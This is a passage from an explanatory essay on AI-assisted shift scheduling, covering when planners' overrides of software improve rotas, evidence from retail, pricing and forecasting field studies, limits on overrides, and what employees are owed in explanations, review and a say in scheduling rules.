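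This is probably too pessimistic for planners. The paradox disappears in the model if people learn as much from working through a case the AI got right as from diagnosing one it got wrong. Making a rota from scratch may come close to meeting this condition, because the planner has to work out how the wishes, qualifications and rest periods fit together whether or not the software would have got it right. A planner who made one rota in six by hand might then keep most of the skill. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an employer could start by giving planners a few rotas with planted errors each year and recording how many they find.

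## When overriding the software improves the schedule

A planner who spots a doubtful recommendation still has to choose a replacement, which may be worse. Employers and researchers disagree about how often the replacement is worse.

The argument for letting planners override software is that they have information about their staff and local conditions that the software lacks, but their judgement also contains noise and bias. A noisy planner asks for nine people one Saturday and eleven the next when nothing relevant has changed, and a biased one always asks for one too many. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make outcomes worse. It adds that people pay more attention to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often without realising it. If that holds for scheduling,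 a planner whose screen highlights overstaffing may concentrate on trimming shifts and forget something only the planner knew, such as that a new starter isn't ready for nights.

Neither argument settles the matter, because the same planner can know something important and still estimate its effect badly.

### What planners know that software doesn't

Much private information is about demand. *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain* reports that forecasts of the labour shops need are less than 1 per cent out over a year but can be 50 per cent out for a single hour. It is an account by C5i, an analytics firm, of a webinar with its adviser Ananth Raman, a Harvard professor. Busy and quiet hours cancel out over a year, but a rota has to be right for each hour. The software often misses a last-minute promotion, a competitor's sale or a problem in one store, all of which the manager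 may know about.

Planners also know things about their employees that the software may not. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, argue that only a store's own manager is in a position to know which employees have children to look after, travel a long way to work or want extra hours. Two employees may have identical records of short rests between shifts, one because she volunteers for extra hours and the other because he feels unable to refuse them. According to BGR, some Amazon warehouse managers said the company's staffing software pulled workers away from areas that urgently needed them, and one said it ignored differences in what individual employees were good at.

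Sometimes the planner knows that the software's data is wrong. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post by a scheduling software vendor, gives the example of an out-of-date skills record, because of which a program treats someone as able to run a production line when they can't. A planner would be right to override the resulting recommendation every week, but correcting the record once would be better.

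### How far to move a recommendation

A simple model shows how an imprecise planner can still improve a schedule. Suppose the software recommends ten people every Saturday, but the number needed is ten plus a local factor *L*, which averages zero. The variance of *L*, the average of its square, is 4, so the recommendation is typically off by about two people. Only the planner can estimate *L*, and the estimate has an error *e* that is unrelated to *L*. This error also averages zero but has a variance of 9, so the planner's estimate is typically off by about three people.

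A planner who accepts the recommendation makes an error of *L*, with a variance of 4. Using their own estimate instead replaces that error with *e*, which raises the variance to 9. If these were the only choices, the employer should tell the planner not to override the software.

But the planner can also move part of the way. Moving a share *w* of the distance from the recommendation to the planner's own estimate removes that share of *L* and lets in the same share of *e*. The variance of the remaining error is

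4(1 − *w*)² + 9*w*².

The variance is smallest when *w* is 4/13, or about 31 per cent. It is then 36/13, or about 2.8, well below the 4 for the software alone. A planner who thinks Saturday needs 13 people should therefore schedule 11.

More generally, if *a* is the variance of the local factor and *b* is the variance of the planner's error, the best share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is above zero whenever the planner knows anything relevant that the software doesn't, so a complete ban on overrides always wastes useful knowledge. But planners with useful knowledge can easily do harm by being too sure of it. In the example, moving less than 8/13 of the way, twice the best share, improves on the software's schedule, and moving further makes it worse.

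Making only a small adjustment to the software's figure also limits the damage from a planner's bias. Suppose the planner overestimates by two people every time, in addition to their other errors. If they use their own estimate alone, the average squared error is 13. If they move 4/13 of the way from the software's figure toward their own, it is about 3.1, which is still better than the software alone. An employer that has kept records could find the bias and subtract it.

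Planners can enter their own estimate and let the software combine it with its forecast, so they needn't do the arithmetic themselves. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a method of this kind, called Human-Guided Learning, in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The algorithm learns how much weight to give human judgement and its own predictions. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those from several established methods, including letting people adjust the algorithm's forecast directly.

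Asking people for an estimate may also make them more willing to accept the result. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi describes a field experiment at a drinks vending machine company. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which products to stock, but less so once the algorithm used their own forecasts.

The model covers only how many people to schedule, and it treats one person too many as no worse than one too few, which few wards would accept. It also assumes that planners form their own estimate independently, although many will have seen the recommendation first and shifted their estimate towards it. It doesn't apply directly to decisions about who works, such as whether to give a nurse Friday off, because the planner has to say yes or no and can't move 4/13 of the way from one answer to the other. If the two possible mistakes are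 equally bad, the planner should override only when the software is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Evidence from scheduling and assigning work

The most direct evidence comes from shops. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies managers who can override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. A version of the study is the first chapter of Caleb Kwon's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024). Kwon presents it there as an account of how managers can raise a store's labour productivity (roughly, what it achieves per hour worked) by overriding the tool.

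This result concerns the planner's own job, and it is evidence against the view that overrides are just resistance to better technology. It shows that managers can raise productivity by overriding the software, but not that a typical override does so or that employees prefer the resulting shifts.

Store managers often override scheduling software. C5i reports that they adjust its schedules 66 per cent of the time. Indeavor cites a Harvard write-up of a study of 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84 per cent of them. Both figures come second-hand from companies with a commercial interest. C5i's account also warrants caution because it describes the research as covering over a trillion shifts. The 14 million retail employees it counts in the United States would need almost 300 years to work that many, at 250 shifts a year each.

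Even if the percentages are right, they don't measure the quality of the overrides. Managers might change 84 per cent of shifts because they know the neighbourhood, because they distrust computers, or because the system has the wrong opening hours. Indeavor favours bad data as the explanation, but it also offers a fix for bad data. Managers who change that many shifts are clearly making decisions, so they can hardly blame the software for the shifts they changed.

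Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested a different kind of allocation decision, about who does which task. They ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts receive lists of cases to complete. They randomly assigned analysts to get their lists from either a manager or an algorithm. Separately, they randomised suggested completion dates for individual cases. Replacing the managers' lists with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while suggested dates increased it by about 4.

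The experiment assigned the two kinds of list to analysts at random, so the 5-point loss probably reflects the lists rather than the people. The managers used their discretion to match cases with analysts, which depends heavily on knowledge that seldom gets into a database. The experiment therefore supports managers' judgement about who should do what. But it compared managers' lists with an algorithm's, so it doesn't show what managers would have achieved by correcting the algorithm's lists. Sharing the work fairly also matters, and a manager can get cases finished on time by giving all the hard ones to the same two reliable people.

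### Evidence from stock and prices

Most field studies of overrides are about goods. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how letting managers override a data-driven tool affected profit at a car parts retailer. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions. The managers did better than the tool with products whose sales were growing, and worse with mature and declining ones.

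A possible reason, based on the model, is that a growing product has a short and misleading sales history, so the software misses a lot that the manager can add. A brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years is easier to predict. The nearest equivalent to a growing product in scheduling might be a new ward or a store that has just changed its opening hours, but this is a guess that an employer would have to test.

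Overrides can also go wrong when managers have private information and good incentives but keep pursuing an old goal. This seems to have happened at the fashion chain Zara, which introduced a tool for setting clearance prices. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) report that a pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara then extended the tool to other countries but left the final price to each country's manager, whose incentive pay was proportional to revenue. It expected managers to follow the tool voluntarily. In the winter sales of 2010, they followed it 61.0 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 per cent in countries with franchises.

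When managers departed from the recommendation, they usually chose a lower price, often by marking down clothes that the tool would have left alone. They still judged prices by how many weeks it would take to sell the remaining stock, as they had before the tool arrived. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week of stock made a manager 0.91 percentage points more likely to deviate. Leaving some clothes unsold can raise revenue, but unsold clothes are easier to see than lost revenue. A planner may have the same difficulty, because everyone notices an uncovered shift, but the tiredness of the nurse who covers it may not appear on any screen.

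Workload affected Zara's two groups of managers differently. For each extra price they had to set in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.64 points more likely to deviate, apparently because they fell back on their old rule. Franchise managers became about 1.5 points less likely to deviate, though the evidence for this is weaker. A heavy workload could likewise lead a planner to change more or less of a schedule.

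Zara then began showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. A year later it added each manager's own result for the same week of the previous year as a comparison. Franchise managers then followed the tool about 9.5 points more often, compared with managers of Zara's own stores. The increase was 15.3 points among those who had followed it least, while the quarter who had followed it most did so 4.7 points less often.

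Revenue also improved, but Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the improvement may have had other causes. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from one author's business school, reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. This could mean that their overrides were mistaken, or that managers in countries with unusual markets both sold less and had better reasons to disagree.

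In other cases the software was missing something. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca contrast Zara with several studies in which the algorithm improved after people worked out why its users kept overriding it. One is a large field experiment in warehouse operations by Sun and colleagues, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. An employer that treats overrides only as disobedience does not learn what the software is missing.

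### Overrides of forecasts

Forecasting is closer to scheduling than pricing is, because a rota starts with a forecast. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low, and they made smaller changes as the system improved. But they reacted more strongly to errors from a system they thought of as AI, even when it performed as well as the traditional one. A planner who has just seen the AI make a serious mistake may therefore change its next recommendation too much.

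The researchers advise people to override the system only when they know about a special event that it doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or bad weather. This rule is sensible for setting headcounts but too narrow for deciding who works, because the planner often knows about something permanent, like an employee's two-hour commute.

Two other studies seem to conflict on whether people help more when demand is uncertain. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared different degrees of human involvement in demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a large Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with near-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. By contrast, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*,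 which uses data from a large retailer, finds that managers improve forecasts by selectively overriding them when historical data is limited or uncertainty is high, but that overrides can harm forecasts when managers respond to pressure from others or have badly designed incentives.

Under the model, both findings could be right because "high uncertainty" can describe two different situations. If demand is uncertain because of a local event that the planner knows about, the variance *a* is large and the planner should move further from the recommendation. If demand is fluctuating for reasons nobody understands, the planner's own error *b* grows, and the planner should leave more to the software.

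The timing results give some support to letting a ward manager revise a draft rota six weeks ahead, and less to letting a warehouse manager override a new recommendation every few minutes. But the people forecasting online orders couldn't see customers waiting. A warehouse manager who sees parcels piling up at one station has information about the next ten minutes that those forecasters lacked.

### Limiting overrides

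If some overrides help and many do harm, an employer could limit their number. Zhao, Han and colleagues (*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system recommended how much of each product to restock. Some workers could not override it, others could override it freely, and a third group could reduce the recommended amount for at most two products per machine.

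| Workers' freedom to override | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Workers with the limit achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues say the limit worked because it made workers choose which products were most worth overriding. The benefit was greatest for experienced workers and, as in the car-parts experiment, for products that were still growing. They recommend the policy for logistics and resource planning as well as retail.

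Amazon's internal planners wanted to limit how far a manager could depart from a recommendation, rather than how often. Suppose that a planner in the model is overconfident and always replaces the software's number with their own estimate. Limiting this planner to one person above or below the recommendation reduces the average squared error from 9 to about 3.1, assuming *L* and *e* both follow a bell curve. That is better than the software alone, because even a planner who gets the size of a change badly wrong is usually right about its direction.

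Suppose instead that the software is exactly right on 24 Saturdays out of 25, and on the other one a festival that only the planner knows about doubles the number of people needed from ten to twenty. The software alone schedules ten people too few for the festival, so its average squared error is 100/25, or 4, the same as before. A planner who can change the schedule freely gets every Saturday right. Under the one-person limit, the planner can schedule only eleven people for the festival, nine too few, and the average squared error is 81/25, or about 3.2.

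The table adds a limit on the number of overrides, which allows one override of any size in 25 Saturdays. It assumes the planner uses that override where they disagree with the software most.

| Rule | Average squared error with frequent small differences, seen unclearly | Average squared error with a rare festival, seen clearly |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 4 | 4 |
| Free overrides | 9 | 0 |
| At most one person more or fewer | 3.1 | 3.2 |
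| One override in 25 Saturdays | 5.1 | 0 |

Limiting the size of overrides works well when the planner often has a vague sense that the software's figure is wrong, but it wastes most of what the planner knows about rare events. Limiting the number of overrides makes better use of that knowledge but is less suited to frequent, vague doubts. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one field study in which departures from a prescribed policy helped only if they were small, and another in which they helped only if they were large. The vending workers' knowledge seems to have been mostly about a few products, which would explain why limiting the number of overrides suited them.

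An employer therefore needs to know what kind of private information its planners have before it chooses a limit. It should also consider which changes the limit applies to. If a ward manager may make only two changes to a monthly rota and has used both to fix staffing levels, she cannot change it again for a nurse whose father has died. The vending experiment did not have this problem because it dealt with drinks, which have no personal circumstances to consider.

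### What counts as a better schedule

Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether an override worked, because planners override more on unusual days. Suppose a store normally serves 90 per cent of customers within five minutes. On festival days, it would serve 60 per cent in that time with the software's schedule and 75 per cent with the manager's, and the manager overrides only on those days. The store's records will therefore show 75 per cent on days with an override and 90 per cent on days without one. A head office that compares these figures will conclude that overriding lowers the share by 15 percentage points, when it raises it by 15 on the days it is used. Random assignment avoids this error, which is a good reason to trust the vending and Peruvian experiments more than a log of overrides.

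Choosing how to judge an override is a harder problem. Most of the studies of stock, prices and forecasts used profit, revenue, sales, stock levels or accuracy. Those measures are reasonable for vending machines and coats, but a staff schedule also affects the people on it. Sales and labour cost don't show whether the schedule is fair or allows them enough sleep.

Suppose the software gives an employee a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning. The store manager lets her start four hours late on full pay and brings in a colleague to cover. At $15 an hour, the override costs $60 and adds no sales, so it is a mistake if judged only by sales and labour cost. But Gallino and Apaolaza cite estimates that replacing a frontline worker costs between 50 and 200 per cent of a year's wages. If she earns $15,000 a year, replacing her would cost at least $7,500, so the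 override pays for itself if it makes her 0.8 percentage points less likely to leave. Even if she would never have left, it gives her a night's sleep, a benefit the accounts don't record.

Some of the benefits to employees eventually show up in the employer's accounts. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes a randomised experiment at the clothing retailer Gap in 2015 and 2016 that tested ways to make schedules more predictable and otherwise better for employees. Productivity in the stores rose by 5.1 per cent, because sales rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent. Employees worked harder and were late less often. The experiment tested a set of scheduling practices rather than individual overrides, but it shows that a schedule can suit employees better without costing the employer money.

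*The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) finds that inexperienced workers, especially new hires, are more vulnerable to inconsistent schedules. In the third chapter of the thesis, Kwon reports that such schedules can also increase lateness and absence. Kwon argues that they may help managers match staff to demand but harm employees' well-being and performance. Overriding the software is therefore not always better for employees. An override that moves three people to a busier afternoon may look successful that day but cause absences a fortnight later.

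Overriding the software is not always fair, either. When managers at the Taiwanese hospital made rosters by hand, they gave junior nurses far more than their share of night shifts, and the software corrected this. A manager who can override freely can protect a tired employee or reward a friend, and both may look the same in an override log.

Employers can measure more of an override's effect on the schedule than they usually do. Gallino and Apaolaza analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million employees at 20 American retail chains, using records that nearly every retailer already keeps. They measured five aspects of a schedule: how consistent it is from week to week, how much notice employees get, how often managers grant their requests, how tiring the sequence of shifts is, and whether some employees get worse treatment than their colleagues. An employer could calculate these five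 measures before and after each override.

They then looked for the aspects of scheduling that best predicted who would leave. Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice lost about 5 per cent of employees a month on average, while those that gave less than a week lost 7 to 8 per cent. But there were plenty of exceptions. The chain with the lowest turnover granted only two-thirds of requests, and at two chains scheduling had almost no effect on turnover. Part-time and newer employees responded more to short rests and unstable start times, whereas full-time and longer-serving employees cared more about fairness and consistency. The study can't prove that better schedules kept people in their jobs, since chains that give more notice may also be better employers in other ways. It does suggest that a single set of weights chosen at head office for every store will suit some employees badly.

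Turnover isn't a full measure of fairness either. An employee who can't afford to quit will stay however bad her shifts are, so a manager or a program can give her all the bad shifts without raising turnover.

### The case for narrowing discretion

The evidence supports limiting planners' discretion over some decisions, but not as a general policy. The case is strongest for headcounts in stable workplaces with long records, where the software has plenty of data to learn from and the planner has less to add. The car-parts and vending experiments suggest that unrestricted overrides can do harm in these conditions. An employer could reasonably limit overrides in such workplaces if it has first tested the limit on its own staffing and exempts known special events.

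The evidence for restricting decisions about who works is much weaker. The Peruvian experiment is evidence against it, and the experiments with goods involved no employees who had been ill or who couldn't work with a particular colleague. For these decisions, an employer would do better to check whether a planner's changes are fair than to limit their number.

An employer that limits managers' discretion over the schedule also takes on more responsibility for the results. Suppose a store manager knows that a festival will bring in more customers, but can add only one person to the ten the software recommends. The manager can add that person and warn head office, which is then responsible for any remaining shortage.

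## What employees are owed when a schedule is set

A store manager who warns head office about a staff shortage on a shift helps establish who in the company is responsible for it. The employees who will work that shift usually don't hear about the warning. They see a finished schedule on their phones, and one of them may have to miss a family visit because of it.

An employer that uses AI to help plan shifts still has to answer to its employees for the schedule. It owes each employee a reason that fits her own case, access to someone who can reconsider the decision, and a say in the rules behind it. It doesn't owe her the shift she wants, because somebody has to work unpopular shifts such as Christmas Day. But an employer that controls people's weekends should be able to justify how it uses that control. Answering to employees also benefits the employer, because they are often the first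 to notice that a schedule is based on a mistake.

### Two refused weekends

Imagine two nurses, Ana and Ruth, who each ask for a weekend off and don't get it. Ana wants to go to her brother's wedding. When she asks her manager why she has to work, the manager says, "The system did it."

Ana knows what produced the rota but not why she is on it. The ward may have nobody else with her intensive-care training that Saturday, in which case she could look for a trained colleague to swap with. She may have had more free weekends than her colleagues, and could wait her turn. Or someone may have entered her request under the wrong date, and she could have it corrected. Without a reason, she doesn't know which to do.

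A useful reason gives an employee the fact that decided her case and what would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) list it in *A cold, technical decision-maker* among several approaches that serve people's needs more directly than general transparency about a program does.

Ana's manager could find such a reason by marking her weekend as free, running the program again and comparing the penalties. Suppose granting the wish removes 1 point but leaves Saturday's late shift one nurse short, which adds 10, so the total rises by 9. The manager can then tell Ana that she can have the weekend if a colleague with the same training takes that shift. If the total rises by only 1 point, the two rotas were almost equally good, and the manager might grant the wish.

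Sometimes the true reason for a scheduling decision is a colleague's private business, such as medical treatment. For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses at a retirement home. The nurses wanted planners to be open about their decisions but didn't want to justify their own requests to everybody. A manager can respect both wishes by saying that a colleague had a more urgent reason, which the manager has checked, without revealing what it was.

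Ruth's manager gives her a proper reason: she has already had two free weekends this month, and most of her colleagues have had one. Ruth replies that she spent one of hers on a compulsory training course. The manager agrees that that weekend shouldn't count, but can't change the rota because head office has locked it.

Ruth knows more than Ana, but she too has to work that weekend. She may be angrier, because she has shown that the refusal rests on a mistake and nobody has acted on it. Her employer owes her both an explanation and a way to have the decision reconsidered, but it can offer only the explanation. Someone other than her manager could reconsider it. A regional office that replies within two days would do, but a complaints procedure that takes six weeks would end long after the weekend.

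Ruth is asking her employer to apply its own rule correctly, but Ana may be asking for an exception. If the program counted everything properly and still refused, she is arguing that a brother's wedding should outweigh the rule. Woodruff and colleagues call the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system "negotiability". They held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought that AI applied rigid criteria and did mechanical tasks well, but was largely incapable of morally complex judgements. The scenarios concerned stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit and law enforcement, so they are only indirect evidence about rotas. Granting Ana an exception also means that a colleague has to work her shift, a burden that exceptions elsewhere may not create, and the manager has to answer to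 that colleague too.

British call centres, where software scores recorded calls, offer some evidence that review matters to employees. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers and interviewed union representatives across eight call centres. According to the representatives, the scores can affect up to 40 per cent of variable pay. Workers seemed less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Employers that allow challenges may also be better in other ways, which could explain the difference, and scoring calls differs from assigning shifts. But Ruth's complaint is much the same as that of a call-centre worker whose manager agrees that a score is wrong and can't change it.

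### Do employees want a person to decide?

Research is divided on whether employees would rather have a person decide than a program, partly because some studies compare software with a manager and others compare it with colleagues.

After their interviews, Uhde and colleagues ran an online experiment with 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany. Each participant read 18 short scenarios in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off but only one could have it. For some participants, the software decided every case, while for the others it asked the two colleagues to find a solution together. Participants then rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7.

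Joint decisions scored 4.84 on average and the software's decisions 4.33. Every scenario gave a reason for the decision, so a lack of reasons can't explain the lower score. Each average has a standard error of 0.20, which measures how far chance is likely to have shifted it, and the gap of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.28. Because the gap is less than twice its standard error, it is fairly weak evidence, although Uhde and colleagues treat it as significant. It also doesn't show that people prefer a manager to software, because no scenario had a manager decide.

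The experiment gave clearer results about what makes a decision fair. In the scenarios, each person had one of three kinds of argument for getting the day off, and the table shows the average fairness rating when each kind won or lost.

| Argument for getting the day off | Rating when it won | Rating when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need, such as a doctor's appointment | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equal shares, such as having had few weekends off | 4.57 | 4.68 |
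| Reward, such as often standing in for sick colleagues | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Before presenting the scenarios, Uhde and colleagues asked participants what fairness in shift scheduling meant to them. Thirty-six of the 51 mentioned equality, 22 mentioned need and none mentioned reward. But participants put need first when they pictured two people competing for one free Saturday. Whether the participant or the colleague got the day off made no clear difference to the ratings.

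A penalty function that counts every refused wish equally matches what people say about fairness in general better than how they judge real conflicts. To take employees' needs into account, the program would require a good deal of private information. For example, Uhde and colleagues point out that childcare is more urgent for a single parent than for someone whose partner is at home. This is a reason to let software divide ordinary shifts equally and have people deal with the conflicts.

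People who object to a decision by software may object to the software itself or only to the lack of a reason. Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, designed a healthcare-scheduling experiment to separate the two. They varied whether a person or an automated system made the decision, and whether it came with no explanation or one of two explanations. An employer could use this design before buying a tool by showing staff the same refused request in each of the six versions.

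The best-known result in favour of software comes from a 15-day warehouse experiment with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reported in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022). The workers were pickers, who collect ordered goods from the shelves and get a new list of items whenever they finish one. Half of them got their lists from a person, and the other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm.

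Although the same rule assigned the lists in both groups, workers who thought an algorithm was assigning the work rated the process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. They also picked 15.56 to 17.86 per cent more efficiently. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among workers most sensitive to fairness.

The experiment covered nearly 4,500 lists but only 50 workers, so a few naturally fast pickers in one group could have affected the result. A second field experiment with different workers had similar results, which makes this less likely. In online experiments, people in the United States also judged assignment by an algorithm to be fairer.

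These results contradict the German ones less than they appear to. The warehouse workers compared an algorithm with a boss, while the nurses compared it with talking to a colleague. The decisions also differ. One list of about 20 items is much like another, and a picker doesn't need to explain personal circumstances, such as a sick child, to get the right one, so consistency matters a great deal and flexibility hardly at all. Many employees will want both in decisions about free weekends.

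*Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (2025) reports on four focus groups held in May and June 2024 with 21 Swiss nurses, supervisors and temporary staff. Eighteen stressed fairness and participation, and 16 wanted flexibility and autonomy, such as being able to swap shifts. Thirteen thought AI could make scheduling fairer and more efficient, while eight worried about its reliability or about losing human oversight. Many hoped AI could serve as a neutral arbiter, drafting a basic plan for people to correct.

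None of them needed any experience of AI scheduling to take part, so their answers are expectations rather than reactions to a real tool. They also heard one another's answers, which makes 18 out of 21 weaker evidence than it sounds. Gerlach et al., who describe the same focus groups in more detail, quote a hospital nurse who thought AI would take the pressure off the people who usually make the tough decisions. That would be a relief for her manager, but it could harm a nurse in Ana's position, because a manager who feels no pressure about a refusal has less reason to reconsider it.

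### Favouritism, real and suspected

The warehouse workers had a sensible reason to prefer the barcode. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that some lists include heavier items or more walking, and that workers worry about fairness when a manager hands out the lists. Managers do have favourites, and Gerlach et al. cite earlier research in which favouritism and strained relationships led to unfair workloads for nurses. Even without favourites, a manager's habits can hurt one group, such as the junior nurses at the Taiwanese hospital.

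Colleagues have favourites too. One nurse told Uhde and colleagues that people are more willing to swap shifts with someone they like or know privately. Participants in the experiment rated it fairer to let colleagues settle conflicts among themselves, but the scenarios specified a neutral relationship with the other person. A nurse whom the team dislikes or doesn't know yet might do better if a program decided.

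Still, not all discretion is favouritism. The managers in the Peruvian experiment by Ferreira and Cermeño León seem to have used theirs well.

The Alibaba experiment also shows that perceived fairness can change without any change in actual fairness. Workers rated one process as much fairer than the other, although the same rule produced both sets of lists. An employer could exploit this by letting a manager choose and telling staff that an algorithm did. This might raise productivity, but the employer would be lying to its staff, and they would lose their best chance of noticing a biased manager.

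People may also accept worse treatment from software without protest. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that workers managed by AI accepted lower pay without losing motivation. The literature it reviews is divided, with some studies finding that workers are more productive under AI, particularly when they expect human managers to be biased. If employees tolerate bad shifts from software as they do low pay, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a rota is fair.

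Employees can also see favouritism where there is none. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses and decides weekend requests by lottery, so that each nurse has a one in four chance of being refused each month. The chance that a particular nurse is refused three months in a row is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. But the chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, about 27 per cent. A nurse who is refused three times in a row will probably suspect the manager, although nobody has done anything wrong. Real favouritism may be harder to spot, because if the manager lets one friend choose her holidays first and treats everyone else alike, each of the other 19 loses only a little.

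An employer therefore needs to ask employees whether the schedule seems fair and also keep a running count of each person's nights, weekends and refused requests over several months. The count would clear the manager in the lottery case of suspicion, and the program could use it to make a third refusal in a row less likely. But a count can't settle every dispute, because someone first has to decide whether fairness means equal shares or meeting needs. A rota that gives everyone two free weekends is fair by the first standard and may be unfair by the second.

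### Who should choose the rules?

Ana's manager can explain a refusal and perhaps reverse it, but few ward managers could explain why a refused wish adds 1 point to the penalty rather than 4. Only the people who set that weight can answer for it, which is the main practical reason responsibility can't rest on the planner alone. If the rules always put parents first in the school holidays, a childless nurse could get an accurate explanation and a prompt review every summer and still never have a week off in August. Her complaint about the rule has to reach someone who can change it.

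It also seems right to consult the staff who are scheduled under the rules. A young nurse told Uhde and colleagues that others had assumed she "could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row" because she had no obvious obligations. She said this made her feel like a robot. A head office that gives extra weight to childcare may mean well and not notice that it is treating the free time of staff like her as less valuable. Gerlach et al. ask whether the rules that software follows are fair, and conclude that staff should help define fairness for their own workplace.

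Employees have a stronger claim to choose some of the weights than others. Whether a Sunday counts as much as a night mostly affects how colleagues share the burden, and the employer usually loses little either way. Employees have a weaker claim to decide how a refused request weighs against a missing nurse, because short staffing can also harm patients, who have no vote. A hospital could reasonably set its own minimum staffing and let employees decide how to share the unpopular shifts.

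Most people can say which of two monthly schedules they would rather work, though few can say how many points a night shift should count for. Suppose a nurse would rather work three Sundays than two nights. If a Sunday counts for *s* points and a night for *n*, then 3*s* is less than 2*n*. If she would also rather work one night than two Sundays, *n* is less than 2*s*. With a Sunday at 10 points, a night should therefore count for between 15 and 20 points for her. A ward could ask each nurse a few such questions and use the middle answer.

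If 15 of 22 nurses never work nights, they can vote to treat nights as a minor burden and leave them to the other seven. The employer could prevent this by limiting how many unpopular shifts anyone works and not letting a majority remove the limit. Letting staff schedule themselves doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Gerlach et al. report that when one Swiss hospital tried it, satisfaction didn't increase and the unpopular shifts often still went to the same people.

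Several projects have tried to give employees a larger part in making the rules. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* (2024) describes how Australian nurses and midwives worked out principles for their rosters through a survey, discussion groups and workshops. In Germany, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* suggests tools for works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees. The tools include checklists and a moderated discussion in which representatives help specify what a system should do. The Taiwanese hospital gave its nurses a smaller part, with one elected seat on its fairness committee.

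Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover both the system's introduction and its design. Pannini and Benassi found that many call centres consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the software.

### An experiment on consultation, and what it costs

In a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, the OECD tested whether consultation can help both employers and workers (Milanez, 2025, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*). The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should be designed. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity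 gains and improve the jobs.

This result is promising but more limited than some accounts imply. Aloisi and De Stefano write that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Milanez reports that the people involved "deem" the agreed design to do this, which is a judgement about a simulation, not a measurement of a system in daily use. All three firms were in Germany, where works councils have strong legal rights over workplace technology and managers are used to negotiating with them. Managers at an American retail chain with no union might respond to employees very differently. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in more sectors and countries.

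Employers can reasonably worry that consultation will cost too much and delay a useful tool. Research on German works councils in general only partly reassures them. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* concludes that a works council can raise productivity, but only under specific conditions.

The time needed to choose weights seems manageable for a single ward. Two one-hour meetings with 22 nurses take 44 hours of staff time. The Taiwanese system saved managers 26 hours on each monthly schedule, so savings of that size would offset the meetings in less than two months. A chain with 500 stores would have to work through representatives, which would take less staff time, but the representatives may know little about any particular store.

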